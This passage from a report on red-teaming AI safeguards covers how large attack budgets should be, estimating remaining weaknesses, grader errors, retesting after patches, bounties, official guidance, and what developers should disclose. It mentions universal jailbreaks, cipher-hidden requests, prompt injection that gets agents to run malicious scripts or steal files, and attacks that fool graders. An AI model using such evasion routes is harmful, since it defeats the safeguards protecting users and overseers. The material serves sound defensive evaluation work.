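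This doesn't help with a model like GPT-5.6, which withstood all of FAR.AI's combinations but was broken by AISI's testers. The harder a model is to break with known techniques, the more of the budget should go to attackers who adapt. Those attackers no longer have to be people, since Anthropic's automated attacker Anvil did better than the participants in a bounty. The experts who broke Anthropic's two-stage system also used automated tools, so planning for two separate teams may be a mistake.

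Having two teams does allow a useful check, which ecologists use to estimate how many fish are in a lake. If software finds A different weaknesses, people find B, and M are on both lists, the estimated total is

$$\frac{A\times B}{M}.$$

Suppose software finds 12 weaknesses and people find 10, with 4 in common. The estimated total is 30, and the two teams have found 18, so about 12 remain. The estimate will be too low if both teams find mostly the easy ones, and they might, given the 0.93 correlation. Even so, the estimate is better evidence for stopping than one team's flat curve, and a small overlap is a clear reason to continue.

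### What to tell the testers

Nasr and colleagues recommend that AI companies give human attackers the details of every defense in the system. Real attackers may learn those details anyway, and testers who aren't given them will use part of the attack budget finding them. They advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break a new defense by hand before publishing it, because its inventors are often best placed to see its weaknesses. They also ask researchers to publish the code and give others a simple way to attack the defense.

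Companies already give some outside testers this kind of access. According to the law firm Burges Salmon, AISI and CAISI received documentation, non-public tools and details of the safeguards when they tested Anthropic's and OpenAI's systems. They found universal jailbreaks and ways to hide requests in ciphers when testing several versions of Constitutional Classifiers, and Anthropic changed the design in response.

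Testers also need to know what counts as a success. Cunningham and colleagues found that giving testers sample questions and the grading criteria made them more efficient and improved their submissions. The researchers also stopped requiring credits for model queries, which made testing easier and prevented misuse of the platform.

The disadvantage of using informed testers, like AISI's on GPT-5.6, is that they probably break a system faster than most outsiders could. A developer who wants to estimate how much effort outsiders would need should run a second test with ordinary access and report it separately. If the developer can afford only one test, the one with informed testers is more useful before a release because it finds more problems to fix.

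### Checking the grader

Nasr and colleagues warn that automated graders are also machine learning models, so an attack can fool the grader instead of the defense. They recommend scoring attacks by a measure close to real success and checking what the attacks do, rather than relying on a single automated score.

Reading every flagged answer by hand is manageable even in a large test. If a grader wrongly flags 0.1% of 150,000 failed attacks, someone has to read 150 extra answers. Successful attacks that the grader misses are harder to find because they are mixed in with the other 149,850 failures, so testers should also read a random sample of the answers it passed as harmless.

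In *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026) advise testers to agree on what counts as a violation before they start. They work for Scale AI, which sells red teaming. They suggest scoring what the user asked for separately from what the model provided, and having cybersecurity experts judge whether the result is dangerous. They also count refusing a legitimate request as a failure. Without that rule, a developer could pass by blocking nearly everything.

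### Retesting after a patch

When testers find a jailbreak, the developer usually patches it and continues testing. If the count of failed attacks restarts at zero after each patch, the final result can be misleading.

If an average of one in 50,000 attempts against a system succeeds, and patches don't change that rate, each run of 150,000 attempts has a 5% chance of containing no successful attacks. A developer who keeps patching and restarting until a run has none has a 40% chance of getting such a run within the first ten, and will get one eventually. Unless the developer disclosed the earlier runs, the report on the last one would look the same as a report on a much stronger system that passed the first time.

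Testers need to replay the attack that prompted the patch, but that is a static test. They should also reword that attack and look for new ones, knowing what the patch changed. How much of the original attack budget they should reuse depends on the patch. A new classifier is close to a new defense and needs most of it, while a small change to a threshold needs less.

Cunningham and colleagues add that software errors around the classifiers can act as jailbreaks, so after a change developers should test the whole product, not just the part they changed. They also found that periodic human testing remained necessary, because a developer who relies on synthetic tests may end up fitting the defense to those tests.

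### What a bounty after release adds

A bounty that stays open after release brings in more people, for longer, than a developer could hire beforehand, and they attack the system that customers use. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI have broadly welcomed such programs, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. The agencies compare these programs to the ones companies use to learn of flaws in ordinary software. They have also suggested principles for running them, Professional Security reports.

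Public contests also help compare models. CAISI values them especially for models that already resist known static attacks, because ordinary benchmarks no longer distinguish such models well.

However, as a defense gets stronger, the expected pay per hour from a bounty falls, and skilled people have more reason to work on something else. The maximum reward for breaking Anthropic's final classifier system was $35,000. Even if the one serious vulnerability had earned all of it, participants would have made about $20 per hour on average. When a bounty turns up few successful attacks, the defense could be strong, or the good attackers could have left. The developer can make the result easier to interpret by raising the rewards or paying some experts by the hour.

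A bounty also finds problems only after attackers have had access to the same system. That is acceptable if a developer can quickly stop the harm with a patch, but a bounty is a poor substitute for testing before release when a single successful attack could do lasting damage.

### What official guidance asks for

AISI's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* sets out five steps for developers:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent, ideally including which attackers they should stop and under what assumptions.
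2. List the safeguards, including those that keep dangerous users out and those that keep the protection effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that they work, and have outsiders either gather it or assess it.
4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks can weaken a safeguard that was good enough at release.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan together justify the claim, and preferably let outsiders review the reasoning.

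AISI's summary of the steps does not specify a number of queries or hours. That is reasonable, because the number depends on the first step. A safeguard against curious beginners needs a much smaller test than one against a well-funded group. But without a set number, a developer can follow all five steps with a small budget, unless an outside reviewer objects.

AISI's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* connects testing to risk more directly through an example safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to release. Red teaming provides an estimate of the effort needed to evade the safeguards, and that estimate goes into a model of the overall risk. Under this approach, a test that ends with a jailbreak after 40 hours is still useful, because the time taken helps estimate that effort.

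For prompt injection in agents, CAISI recommends attacks optimized for the system under test, repeated attempts, and separate results for each harmful task. Its own experiment with repeated attacks, described earlier, used 25 attempts at each of five tasks. Even on single attempts, success rates varied widely between tasks, which the average did not show. The attack that made the agent run a malicious script worked often. A more elaborate theft of files worked less often but could do far more harm than sending a harmless email. A developer could use the results for each task to decide where to use more of the attack budget, favoring the tasks with the worst consequences.

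Other US guidance covers related subjects. CAISI's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a draft on automated benchmarks, and its *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* acknowledges that consistent practices "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* introduces a report on the statistics of such benchmarks. Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say best practices for monitoring after release are also at an early stage. In June, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof, based on Gödel's reasoning about the limits of formal systems, that it says supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI security.

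The newest draft, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), is about uplift, meaning how much a model improves what a person can do. NIST requested comments on it in November. Uplift helps determine how bad a jailbreak would be, and so how small r has to be.

None of this sets a required attack budget. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published in October, AISI (2026) wrote that it isn't seeking to mandate requirements. It said it wants to help the industry develop best practice that could later inform formal standards.

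### What developers disclose

Developers report their testing in units that are hard to compare. Anthropic counted attempts and hours for Fable 5's public bounty, while OpenAI counted GPU hours for its automated search of GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reported that four private firms found no jailbreak of the kind they sought.

Anthropic's figures are the easiest to use. None of the 100,000 attempts produced a universal jailbreak, so the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of about one in 33,000 on the chance that a single attempt would produce one. This assumes the attempts were independent, which is open to doubt. Converting GPU hours into attempts requires knowing how many queries the search made and how different they were.

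All four firms failed to find such a jailbreak, but four is a small number of trials. If each firm had the same chance q of finding one, all four would fail with probability (1 − q)⁴, which stays above 5% until q reaches about 53%. Their failure therefore doesn't rule out that an equally skilled fifth firm would have about a 50% chance of success. OpenAI could make the result more informative by disclosing how long each firm worked and what it knew about the safeguards.

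### The case against ever-larger budgets

Doubling the budget only halves the upper bound on r. To lower it from one in 50,000 to one in 500,000, testers need 1.5 million attempts without a success. At 100 attempts an hour, that takes 15,000 hours, or about nine months for ten full-time testers, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

Delaying a release also has drawbacks for the public. Oathout and colleagues point out that most people who ask AI models for help with security are defenders. Holding back a model that finds software flaws leaves defenders with weaker tools, while attackers may be able to use a competitor's model with worse safeguards. Anthropic released Fable 5 with very broad biology filters to avoid delaying the model.

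Cost is a strong argument against large attack budgets in human testing but a weak one in automated testing, where 1.5 million queries would cost about $750 at the price AISI paid. Developers can also reduce delay by testing safeguards while they are still training the model, as Anthropic partly did when it ran Fable 5's public bounty on an older model with similar safeguards. However, the test then covers a slightly different system.

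Diminishing returns are a better reason to stop, but they apply mainly to repeating one method. CAISI's red teamers raised the success rate from 11% to 81% by writing new attacks, and repeating the old attack could not have revealed this weakness. Once testers have made enough attempts to support their claim, money is usually better spent on another team or another kind of attack than on more repetitions.

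Nasr and colleagues argue that testing can never prove a defense robust, only fail to show that it is broken. On this view, a developer should ask whether the testers tried seriously to break the defense, and 150,000 weak attempts don't meet that standard. Nasr and colleagues also warn against treating resistance to their own attacks as the goal, because developers could then fit defenses to those attacks, just as they fitted earlier defenses to static prompts.

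### What a report has to state

An attack success rate is interpretable only if readers can tell what it is a rate of and how hard the attackers tried. At a minimum, a report should give:

- the exact model and safeguards, and whether account bans and other monitoring were active during the test
- the number of goals, attempts and successes, with the ASR per attempt and at several values of k
- the definition of a success, who or what judged it, how often the judge was wrong, and how many successes a person checked
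- the number of testers, their skill, what they knew about the defense, what feedback they received and how the developer paid them
- the queries, hours and money spent, including time spent developing attacks before the test
- the stopping rule, when the last success occurred, and every patch or restart along the way
- how often the same safeguards refused harmless requests

The report should also include the counting method. Cunningham and colleagues counted queries only from people whose requests the classifiers refused more than 5% of the time, to leave out those who weren't attacking. They estimated the total hours from usage logs in five-minute blocks, but the testers reported the time they spent on each successful attack. Counting every account or using longer blocks could give quite different totals for the same test.

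The cinema could truthfully report a "0% attack success rate" after 15 days if it counted only universal jailbreaks. A more useful report would state that two testers who knew the chatbot's instructions, and one automated search, made 150,000 attempts over 15 days for $15,000. They got five endings, all in the first three days, and found no strategy that worked for most films. Readers could then see that the test relied on only two people's ideas.
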